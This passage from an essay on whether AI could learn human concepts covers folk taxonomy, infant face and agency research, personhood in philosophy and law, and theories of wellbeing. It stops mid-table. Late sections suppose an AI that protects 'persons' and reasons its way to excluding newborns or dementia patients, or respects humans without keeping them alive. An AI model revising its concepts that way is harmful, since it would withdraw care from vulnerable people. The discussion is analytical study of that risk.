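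Children who don't extend a fact from dogs to people may have reasons other than treating humans as the model animal. In an earlier study, rural white children often explained that "people are not animals". Medin and Atran also describe tests in which Yukatek Maya children aged four and five in Mexico were no more willing to generalise from humans than from other living things. But older Yukatek children and adults generalised to other mammals more from animals than from people, so they too treated humans as somewhat special.

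Ideas about upbringing show a similar separation. Yukatek children and adults expected an animal adopted at birth by another species to grow up like its birth parents, even in traits they had never heard of. But in a separate study of human adoption, children aged seven to ten in a remote village in Madagascar expected an adopted child to resemble the adoptive parents. Medin and Atran doubt this result, partly because adoption there usually involves relatives and isn't permanent.

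Adults in the United States and Japan also make an exception for people. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* compared their beliefs about the same basic abilities in humans and animals. In one of its studies, participants attributed these abilities to newborn animals 63% of the time and to newborn humans 36% of the time. They usually explained the human abilities as learned.

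An AI trained on human writing would encounter people classified both as animals and as separate from animals. Zoology books list humans among the mammals, but a restaurant's ban on animals doesn't apply to its customers. Both concepts of a human pick out the same people today, but they lead to different conclusions about whether a fact or rule about animals applies to those people.

### Word meanings in 41 languages

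*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. Software processed Wikipedia in each language and placed words close together if they occurred in similar contexts. The researchers translated each word's 100 nearest neighbours into another language and checked whether the closest ones were still the closest there. A score of 1 would mean an identical pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

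Of the 21 domains, quantity, time and kinship aligned best. Animals came fifth, the body thirteenth, emotions and values fifteenth, farming and vegetation seventeenth, and the house and its contents last. If the structure of the world determined the meanings of words, the names of natural objects should have aligned best. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "branch" and "feather" only 0.12. These scores are not as low as they look, because English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53.

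Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the internal structure of those domains. Once a culture counts in tens, "five" has a fixed relation to "ten". English "Tuesday" and Danish "tirsdag" align very well, though no natural feature distinguishes Tuesdays from other days. So people can agree closely on a concept because they share an invention. Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even for words about animals and the body.

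Lewis, Cahill and colleagues reached a different conclusion about natural objects in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023). Thompson and colleagues had found no relation between how concrete a word was and how well its meaning aligned across languages. Lewis and colleagues used 10,000 words in 35 languages and compared every word with every other, instead of only with its nearest neighbours. When they sorted the words into ten bands from abstract to concrete, concreteness and agreement across languages had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly the same in essays that people from the same language backgrounds had written in English. Agreement between languages was also higher for relations within a cluster of related words than for those between clusters, much as neural networks are more alike in which items are neighbours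 than in the exact distances between items.

The larger sample makes the second result more convincing, but both methods measure the contexts a word appears in rather than what it refers to. English and Finnish speakers could agree on what counts as a feather and still write about feathers in different contexts. As with neural networks, a high score for "person" wouldn't show that speakers of two languages apply the word to the same beings. These languages also have sizeable Wikipedias, so their speakers have had far more contact with one another than the Arfak people had with zoologists.

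### Nature or the human mind

Medin and Waxman contrast two explanations for why folk classifications agree. Berlin thinks some groups stand out in nature like "beacons on the landscape of biological reality". Atran thinks the agreement may reflect universal properties of the human mind. An AI that studied animals should find the same groups if Berlin is right, but it might not if Atran is right, because everyone in these studies had a human brain, human senses and similar needs.

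Atran's main evidence comes from an experiment with 12 Itza' and 21 people from Michigan. They answered more than 50 questions, such as whether a disease that affects all black vultures would affect all vultures, or all birds. Both groups became much less willing to generalise beyond a generic species, such as vultures or oaks, to a broader group, such as birds or trees. The Americans' answers are surprising because they usually can't tell a beech from an elm. In another study, American students on a nature walk called 75% of the species they saw just "tree". Yet the Michigan group expected important biological facts to hold for beeches or elms rather than for trees in general.

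Atran argues that they couldn't have learned this by looking at trees, so the human mind must be disposed to expect living things to come in species, each with its own hidden nature. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who knows dogs and cats well could guess that oaks and elms work the same way, without any special faculty for biology. If evolution did give people this expectation, it was probably because it usually led them to the right conclusions about plants and animals. Real patterns in nature would then still explain part of the agreement.

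Sources that hunters and farmers can't perceive, such as DNA, give better evidence that another kind of mind would form the same groups. DNA usually confirms the folk groups for large, familiar animals, but it shows that grouping the opossum with skunks and porcupines is a mistake. A system that learned from genomes would probably have a group for dogs and one for humans, but it wouldn't repeat that mistake. It also wouldn't find the line that many people draw between humans and all animals, because genetically we are another mammal. It would have to learn that line from how people treat one another.

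## What infants recognise as a face, an animal or an agent

The adults Berlin and Atran studied had spent years among people and animals. Newborns have seen almost nothing, so their responses can help separate what is built into the human brain from what a learner learns by looking.

### Faces in the first hour of life

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than scrambled versions or a blank head shape. They had probably never seen a whole human face, because the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial masks.

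Most psychologists ignored this result for over a decade, partly because other studies had found that one-month-olds looked at faces and scrambled faces for equally long. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. The babies' eyes followed a face through 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank shape through 21. Arranging the features as a face therefore increased tracking, but by less than adding scrambled features to a blank shape did.

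*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) explained why the preference for faces seemed to vanish at one month. Babies of about four weeks still followed a face further than scrambled patterns when they had to turn to keep it in view, but by six weeks they no longer did. When babies looked at a picture straight ahead, they showed no preference for faces at five weeks and a clear one at ten.

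Morton and Johnson concluded that infants respond to faces through two mechanisms. One, which they called Conspec, turns a newborn towards anything arranged roughly like a face, and probably lies in parts of the brain below the cortex. The other, Conlern, learns what faces look like and, in the second month, starts to control where babies look. Conlern may not be specialised for faces, because a general learning system would become good at them if Conspec kept directing the baby's attention to them.

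Morton and Johnson found no sign that very fast learning explains the newborns' preference. In a second group of 41 babies, those tested two hours after birth preferred the face no more strongly than those tested after 20 minutes.

The same group found that the newborn's template is crude. Newborns followed the drawn face further than they followed three black squares arranged like an upside-down face. But they didn't reliably follow it further than three squares placed where the eyes and mouth would be, and one-day-olds in a later experiment tended, if anything, to follow the squares further. Newborns turned far more for a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight than for the face.

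Some psychologists therefore doubt that newborns have a face template. *Newborns' preference for faces* (2002) found that the preference depended on a pattern having more features in its upper half than in its lower half, which is true of faces but also of many other things. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, but by three months only the preference for faces remains.

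Morton and Johnson's best evidence for a template comes from an experiment by Kleiner with 48 newborns. She made a picture with the same amounts of coarse and fine detail as a face but the layout of a lattice. Babies spent 69% of their looking time on the face, so they were responding to more than the overall strength of the pattern. Kleiner drew a different conclusion, and the result may still be compatible with a preference for top-heavy patterns.

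The difference hardly matters for a newborn. Morton and Johnson point out that the template only has to pick out a parent's face from the other things a baby commonly sees, and few other things in a delivery room have two dark blobs above a third. The template would be a poor proxy in a shop full of dolls, because the dolls would match it too.

Other animals also seem to have this template. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises don't look after their young, so a hatchling has no parent to find. The bias may be very old, and it may have evolved for reasons unrelated to recognising one's own kind.

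### Movement and goals

Movement provides another early cue. When adults watch a film of an animal walking in the dark with small lights attached to its body, they see an animal walking even though only the dots are visible. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them such films. The chicks tended to approach dots that moved like a hen, but also dots that moved like a cat, even though cats prey on chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues think the bias directs a chick towards anything that moves like a vertebrate, which is usually its mother, so that it can learn the details from that animal.

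Human babies have a similar bias within days of birth, according to *I like the way you move*, a review of the experiments that followed. But the bias seems to be towards how the dots move rather than the shape they make. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* notes that newborns don't prefer a coherent walker to one whose dots have been scrambled.

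Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) found the opposite in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*. They showed babies two moving dots, only one of which sped up and slowed down as a living body would, and the babies looked longer at the other dot. Méary and colleagues suggested that this dot's movement surprised the babies, which would mean that newborns have expectations about how living things move. That may be right, but if longer looking can mean either liking or surprise, almost any difference in looking time will count as evidence that babies recognise living things.

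This ambiguity affects much of what psychologists know about infants. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies and found that infants look longer both at things that look new and at events that conflict with what they expect, and that each has its own effect. A good experiment therefore has to test a case where the two predict different results.

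In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed nine-month-olds a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the person reached to the same place as before, and so took the other toy. In others the person reached to the new place for the original toy. The infants looked longer when the person took the other toy, even though the arm moved just as before, so they had apparently noticed which toy the person was trying to get.

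Infants who saw a rod about the size of an arm touch the toy did not show this pattern. Woodward also found the pattern in six-month-olds when a human hand grasped the toy, but not when a mechanical claw closed on it. Many laboratories have since repeated the finding with hands.

Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, usually don't expect a person to reach for a particular object. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reviews two decades of research on whether infants need to reach for things themselves before they can understand other people's reaching. Infants come to expect a person to reach for a particular object after wearing "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys, but under some conditions they do so without any training. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), three-month-olds learned either that a person wanted a certain object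 or that she wanted to reach a certain place, depending on which reaches they had seen, so at least some of the ability comes from watching.

In later studies, infants also treated puppets and animated shapes as having goals. Their category of agents therefore leaves out a rod but includes a triangle that moves in the right way. It is wider than "human" and, since a triangle isn't alive, wider than "animal" too.

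### Helpers and hinderers

Some psychologists think infants go further and judge agents by how they treat others. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character that was trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the second and third characters, nearly all the infants reached for the helper.

Other researchers had trouble repeating this famous result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and found that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. The largest attempt came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five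 and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object instead of helping anyone, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

The meta-analysis *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, and estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly. If the true figure in the hill test were 64%, the ManyBabies laboratories would almost never have got 49% with so many infants. Either the hill test is unusually bad or small studies have inflated the average. The meta-analysis found smaller effects in larger studies, which suggests that small studies are the reason, though both explanations could be true.

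*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different scene, in which a bear drops its ball and a rabbit either returns it or runs off with it. The infants watched on video calls at home. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other. This is a large effect (a Cohen's d of 0.98, or an average preference about one standard deviation above chance), but the sample is small. When one of the rabbits acted out of character in the last of its five appearances, only one analysis found a preference for the nicer rabbit. When it did so in the first, the infants showed no preference.

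In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, look back on a decade of ManyBabies projects. They can't tell whether the helper result failed to replicate because infants lack the preference, because the method was wrong, or because of something else, such as the pandemic. The failure doesn't cast much doubt on Woodward's finding, since infants could understand that one character wants to climb a hill without caring who helps it. But it weakens the idea that people are born with a concept of agents that includes some concern for how those agents fare.

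### Monkeys raised without faces

No one can ethically raise a child without letting it see faces, but two groups of researchers have done this with monkeys. Sugita (2008) raised infant Japanese macaques for months without letting them see any face. *Face processing in animal models* reports that, when first shown pictures, the monkeys still preferred both human and monkey faces to other things. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces, and its preference narrowed to the kind it saw. This is close to what Morton and Johnson's account predicts, in which experience makes a rough built-in bias more specific.

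Arcaro and colleagues (2017) got a different result when they raised macaques for a year without letting them see faces. The researchers wore masks and used room dividers to keep the monkeys from seeing one another, but the monkeys could still see the researchers' hands and bodies. In normal monkeys, some patches of the visual cortex respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the experimenters' later review, reports that the deprived monkeys had no such patches, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face patches never became as strong as those of normal monkeys.

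The two results are partly compatible, because Sugita measured where monkeys looked and Arcaro's group mainly measured how the cortex was organised. A primitive detector below the cortex could guide a monkey's gaze before any face patches exist. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four normally raised infants with repeated brain scans, and their face patches emerged over the first year.

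But Arcaro and colleagues also tracked the deprived monkeys' eyes and found that they didn't look at faces more than at other things, which directly conflicts with Sugita's findings. The difference in species might explain this, since Arcaro's monkeys weren't Japanese macaques, and infants of different macaque species respond differently to faces. However, *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques that also supports an early, coarse template. With so few animals, it is hard to conclude more.

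Neither experiment suggests that monkeys are born with a concept of their own species. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that monkeys prefer the faces of whichever species they saw early in life, even over those of other monkeys.

### Face-selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can deprive a neural network of faces much more thoroughly than they can a monkey. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, only on images without faces. The network could still tell faces from other objects and one face from another about as well as a normally trained copy. Some of its units also responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in the normal network. It could apparently recognise faces using features it had learned from other objects.

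Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, set a network's connections at random and, without any training, found units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Those units were enough for the network to detect faces, and they shared many characteristics with face-selective neurons in monkeys.

Baek and colleagues think face selectivity could be innate in this way, without evolution having to specify a face. The result may also depend on the pictures used. Pictures of faces resemble one another more closely than pictures of chairs do, so even a random unit will tend to respond to most of them in a similar way, and in some units that response will be strong. If so, faces stand out in the data before the network has learned anything. The architecture still matters, because designers modelled this type of network loosely on the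 visual cortex.

Training changes what such units are good for. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained either to classify objects or to recognise individual faces did poorly at the other task. When they trained one network to do both, it developed largely separate parts for the two tasks without being designed to. The human brain has a similar division. But Dobs's network was trained to tell individuals apart, and an AI that only had to count pedestrians would be less likely to develop such a division.

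*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) used a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex. The researchers identified kinds of video that activated distinct parts of the sheet, then looked for corresponding areas in brain scans of people who had watched videos. They found areas that respond to faces, animals and natural landscapes. They knew of no earlier study that had found the animal and landscape areas by a similar comparison. The face area wasn't quite where earlier studies had put it, perhaps because those studies had used different pictures.

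People and networks also differ in their mistakes. People readily see faces in electrical sockets and the fronts of cars. Some psychologists think that Conspec stays active throughout life, which might explain why. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) notes that automatic face detectors respond to such illusory faces far less often. The paper tests whether models that answer in words call a face-like object "human" because of its apparent face, and how the answer changes with the wording of the categories. Finding a unit that responds to faces wouldn't show this, since the unit may respond to a socket without the model concluding that the socket is a person.

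### What the data supply

The evidence better supports the view that a learner can find the category of faces from the data alone, as it could if networks develop face-selective units just from images. If evolution had to build in a face detector, faces must have been important to our ancestors, but another kind of learner might not find the category from the data. The newborn's face template is compatible with the first view. A baby needs its carers at once, before it has seen enough to learn what a face is, so evolution could have built in a category that the baby would otherwise have learned later.

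The networks also had a head start, because people chose their pictures. Photographers put faces in the middle of the frame, in focus and the right way up, which helps a network in roughly the way Conspec helps a baby. Even the pictures that Xu and colleagues kept showed things people had thought worth photographing. Footage from unattended wildlife cameras would be a fairer test.

Recognising faces also falls far short of having the concept of a person. A portrait has a face but isn't a person, and a person's face may be hidden by bandages. Infants also treat puppets as agents, so their sense of agency doesn't reliably pick out people either. Children correct these errors over several years, as they live with people who answer them, get hurt and object to being treated like dolls. An AI could learn about the difference from what people have written, but it would learn very little about it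 from pictures of faces.

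## Who counts as a person

Writers disagree about which beings are persons. In everyday speech "person" usually just means a human, but the philosopher John Locke distinguished persons from humans in 1694. He retold a traveller's story about a parrot in Brazil that supposedly gave sensible answers to a prince's questions. Locke thought that even if the story were true, the animal would be a rational parrot and not a man. It might still have been a person, because Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He also called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it applies to beings who can answer for what they have done.

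### Locke, Dennett and Warren

Daniel Dennett's "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) lists six conditions. A person is rational, has states such as beliefs and desires, and is treated as a person by others. A person can also treat others as persons in return, use language, and reflect on their own beliefs and desires. Dennett thought each condition was necessary, but that all six together might not be enough. He saw personhood partly as an ideal that humans only approximate, so any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

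Mary Anne Warren proposed five traits of a person in a 1973 defence of abortion: consciousness (especially the ability to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate about indefinitely many things, and self-awareness. She thought the first two or three might be enough to make a being a person, but that a being with none of the five couldn't be one. This comes close to making "person" a cluster concept, which people apply by weighing several features, none of them necessary.

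None of the three philosophers requires a person to be human. Their criteria would probably sort four hard cases as follows, compared with the law in New York:

| Being | Locke | Dennett | Warren | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Patient with advanced dementia | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Great ape | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably | No |
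| Corporation | No | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |

A newborn feels pain but can't yet reason much or think about itself. A patient with advanced dementia may have lost the memories that let her think of herself as the same being over time. Chimpanzees can recognise themselves in mirrors and solve new problems, but they don't have a language like ours. A corporation makes plans and signs contracts through its staff, but feels nothing itself.

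Warren accepted that newborns don't meet her criteria for personhood. She argued in a later postscript that killing one is still usually wrong, partly because other people want it to live. Her reasons don't depend on newborns being persons, so an AI that cared only about persons might not share them.

A cluster concept also needs weights. Suppose a newborn has only one of Warren's traits, consciousness, and a corporation has three: reasoning, self-motivated activity and communication, if its employees' work counts as its own. With equal weights, the corporation scores three and the newborn scores one. The newborn scores higher only if consciousness counts for more than the other three traits combined. Nearly everyone would want that result, but to get it they would have to decide how much each trait matters, and studying newborns or corporations more closely would not settle that.

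### How people compare minds

People who have never read these philosophers still have views about which beings can think and feel. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey asked people to compare 13 characters, two at a time, on a single question, such as which was more able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a robot and God.

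The answers about 18 mental capacities varied along two dimensions. Gray and colleagues called one Experience, which includes hunger, pain and joy, and the other Agency, which includes planning, memory and self-control. God, for instance, scored high on Agency but low on Experience.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for only 8%, so a single scale would capture most of the differences between the characters. But the two dimensions were linked to different moral judgements. When people judged who most deserved punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Gray and colleagues connect this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged.

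These correlations rest on 13 characters, and the typical respondent was a white American of about 30 with some college education. Averages can also hide disagreement. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored low on Agency and in the middle on Experience. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) takes this as a sign that people disagreed about whether either the fetus or the man could feel anything.

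The structure researchers find also depends on how they ask. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found the same two dimensions when they repeated the survey. But they argued that the survey shows how people compare beings, which may differ from how people think mental capacities are related. In four new studies, 1,442 American adults rated 40 capacities, usually for a beetle or a robot. The last study used 21 things, from an adult human to a stapler.

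This time the capacities fell into three groups, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind. The body group included hunger and pain, and the mind group included memory and sight. The heart group included pride, which had belonged to Experience in the earlier survey, and telling right from wrong, which had belonged to Agency. All four studies produced the same three groups, so the difference from the earlier survey is unlikely to be a fluke.

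### What held across countries

Weisman and a larger team later asked similar questions of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6–12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. At every site, adults and children separated thinking from bodily sensation. The sites differed over the social emotions. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the United States, China and Thailand treated these emotions as a separate group, while people in Ghana and Vanuatu divided them between body and mind.

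Neldner and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities. Most participants thought animals had both thoughts and feelings. The researchers estimated that a child of average age, about 11, had a 65% chance of saying that animals' feelings were like ours, but a 78% chance of saying that their thoughts were different. "Different" was the most likely answer about thoughts in every community except one in rural Congo and one in rural Colombia.

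People also seem to agree about the order in which a mind develops. In *How Does the Mind Grow*, adults in six countries thought that abilities such as seeing and feeling pain come early and reflective and evaluative abilities come later. One of the researchers cautioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* that six countries are too few to show that the pattern is universal.

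The distinction between feeling and thinking is therefore probably widespread. But participants in these studies mostly judged what various beings can do, and people who agree about what a newborn can do may still disagree about what they owe it.

### Animals and stones as persons

Many societies count some nonhuman beings as persons. The anthropologist Irving Hallowell used the phrase "other-than-human persons" for beings such as the Thunderbirds of the Ojibwe people in Canada. He once asked an old Ojibwe man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are." Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe didn't regard stones in general as alive, but would accept that a particular stone was alive if someone had seen it move or respond.

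Neldner and colleagues note that many forager societies regard some animal species as persons. Paul Nadasdy, an anthropologist who lived with Kluane hunters in the Yukon, describes animals as giving themselves to hunters, who owe them respect in return. A person in this sense is someone with whom you have mutual obligations but whom you may still kill and eat. An AI that cared about persons only in this way could sincerely respect us without keeping us alive.

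Foraging peoples may not all think like this. In one rural community of Hai//om, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people in Namibia, older children were more likely to deny than to affirm that animals have thoughts. However, the study had only 25 participants in all of Namibia.

### Elephants, rivers and AI in law

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, which includes corporations. In 2022 New York's highest court considered whether an elephant named Happy was one. The Nonhuman Rights Project was trying to use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment, to move her from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. Years earlier, Happy had stood in front of a mirror and repeatedly touched a white cross that researchers had painted on her head, which suggests that she recognised herself.

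The court ruled against her by five votes to two. One of its reasons was that humans can take on legal duties and animals can't. A newborn can't either, but the majority looked at what the species can do, not the individual. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law otherwise treated as property.

New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people who have lived along it for centuries. The law describes the river as an indivisible, living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea. The Māori tribes and the government each choose one person to act on its behalf. The Whanganui people have a well-known saying, "I am the river and the river is me." Their claim is based on ancestry and mutual obligation, so it doesn't depend on whether the river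 has a mind.

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) rules out personhood for AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements", but preserves it for existing corporations. The first draft of Tennessee's law, which appears in LegiList's *SB 837* (2025), defined a natural person as a living member of Homo sapiens. In April 2026 senators replaced this with a rule that "person" in the state's laws doesn't include AI, software or any kind of machine.

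The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that a donkey wouldn't become human by learning to speak. Locke would have agreed, but he distinguished being human from being a person, so he might still have asked whether the donkey was a person.

These laws are popular. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). But many of the bills share almost identical wording, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, so they don't show that legislators in different states arrived at the same concept independently. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* adds that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also passed laws declaring that embryos are people. Corporations aside, such lawmakers seem to use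 "person" for anything of human descent, whether or not it has a mind yet.

Argentina's government has proposed a more permissive bill, which would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run without human shareholders. BusinessDay reports that the corporation would have legal recognition but the AI itself would not be a legal person. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes that a human would still have to answer for the corporation's debts. Senators resumed committee debate on the bill in August 2026 (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

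Opponents and defenders of AI personhood often ask different questions. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that an entity deserves human-like rights only if it has the right kind of consciousness. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that the most advanced systems, which work in swarms, would have the wrong kind even if they were. AI Frontiers replies to the bans with an argument that doesn't require consciousness. A corporation feels nothing, but it can own property and pay fines, and an AI with goals of its own might obey the law if a court could take away its money or computing power. Hoel and Aguirre mainly ask whether an AI can be a moral patient, while AI Frontiers treats it as an agent that responds to incentives.

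### One concept or several

A healthy adult human is a person by all of these criteria, which supports the view that "person" has a stable core and that people disagree only about borderline cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in 1938 that something like a self is present everywhere, though people express it through different concepts.

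People disagree about more than the edges of "person", however, because they also rank beings in different orders. With "tall", they agree on roughly the same order and draw the line in different places. Idaho's legislators put a corporation above a chimpanzee, while by Warren's criteria the chimpanzee would probably rank higher. Someone who counts an embryo but not an elephant as a person can't be using a stricter or looser version of Locke's standard, because the elephant meets more of it than the embryo does.

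Legal cases are weaker evidence here than they seem, because lawyers use "person" as a technical term, and nobody concludes from a company's legal status that it can suffer. But the disputes over Happy and over embryos are partly about who deserves protection, and Gray's respondents relied on different capacities when thinking about punishment than when thinking about harm. So the word probably covers several concepts: a being that can suffer, one that can answer for its actions, one with standing in court, or one with whom we have mutual obligations. Healthy adults are persons in all four senses, so people rarely need to say which they mean.

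An AI might share some of these concepts more reliably than it shares "person". Whether a being can suffer is at least partly a fact about that being, although a hard one to discover. But Dennett's point about the pass mark suggests that facts about the world don't settle how to weigh a being's capacity to suffer against its inability to reason when deciding whether it is a person.

### If an AI cared about persons instead of humans

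If an AI learned from human data to care about persons, which humans it protected would depend on what it had learned "person" to mean. If it meant a being that can reason and answer for its actions, newborns and patients with advanced dementia might not count, while the AI itself probably would. If it meant a being that can suffer, these humans would count, but so would the more than 20 billion chickens alive at any time. Most readers may think including chickens is a less serious mistake than leaving out newborns, and some won't think it is a mistake.

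People call a newborn a person without checking whether it can reason, so an AI that copied ordinary usage would include newborns. This gives newborns some protection. But an AI that tried to make its concept more consistent might notice that a newborn reasons less well than a pig, and revise the concept to exclude newborns, as Warren did. It could do this without misunderstanding any fact about them.

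Attaching care to "human" would avoid this problem but would leave out any non-humans that deserve protection, such as conscious machines, if they ever exist. An AI could care about both humans and persons, but then humans might have to share its care with a very large number of others. One concern, raised in AI Frontiers, is that a single company could create vast numbers of digital persons with the right to vote.

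The same problem would arise with resources. Suppose an AI reserved a millionth of the Sun's output for persons and divided it equally. Humanity's share would fall below the sunlight Earth receives today only if there were more than about 2,200 persons for every human, or roughly 18 trillion in all. Counting chickens as persons wouldn't bring the total close to that, but counting software that can copy itself might.

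## Whether wellbeing can be identified without making value judgements

However an AI decides who counts as a person, it still needs some idea of what is good for people. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wellbeing includes only things that are good for someone in themselves, so happiness might be part of it but money isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes wellbeing from other kinds of goodness, such as the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a good feature of the painting but isn't good *for* it.

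Two people can know everything that has happened to a third and still disagree about whether her life is going well, though they would rarely disagree in this way about whether she was human. If their disagreement is about values, a learner could predict the world very well without resolving it. This is the most serious objection to the hopeful argument as it applies to wellbeing, and is close to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts.

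### Three theories and one life

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Most philosophers still use his division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one.

Hedonists think that a life goes well if it contains much more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. By this measure, if a good human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, an oyster that gets a hundredth of a unit a year would have a better life if it lived for more than eight million years. Some hedonists accept this odd conclusion. John Stuart Mill avoided it by claiming that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of such high quality that no amount of animal pleasure can match them. Critics reply that if something other than pleasantness makes these pleasures better,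 Mill was no longer a hedonist.

Desire theorists think a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants. Economists like this view because people's choices reveal their preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. Parfit objected by imagining a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but makes people want it intensely every morning. Someone who took it for 40 years would satisfy about 14,600 strong desires, but hardly anyone would envy her. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. This may not solve the problem, since a fully informed mathematician could still want to spend her life counting blades of grass.

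Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. Some philosophers compromise by holding that the things on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

A hypothetical woman, Marta, grows up in a country that forbids women to study, travel alone or choose their work. She has never met anyone who lives differently. She is healthy, loves her family and enjoys most days, and she says she wants nothing else.

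A hedonist would conclude that Marta's life is going well, and so would a desire theorist who looked only at her present desires. A desire theorist who looked at informed desires would ask what she would choose if she understood the alternatives. Philosophers discuss a similar case, an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he can't picture life as a cook or a gardener. But a desire theorist would think that sending Marta to university was good for her only if she came to want an education, because otherwise it wouldn't satisfy any of her desires. An objective-list theorist would think her life was going badly in important ways, because she lacks knowledge and control over her future.

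Suppose someone then offers Marta a machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. It would give her nothing but pleasant experiences for the rest of her life, and she would never know they weren't real. A hedonist would think the machine good for her. Most desire theorists would disagree, because Marta wants her children to be safe, and the illusion that they are safe doesn't satisfy that desire. An objective-list theorist would object that she would lose her real friendships and most of her contact with the truth.

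| Marta's situation | Hedonism | Informed desires | Objective list |
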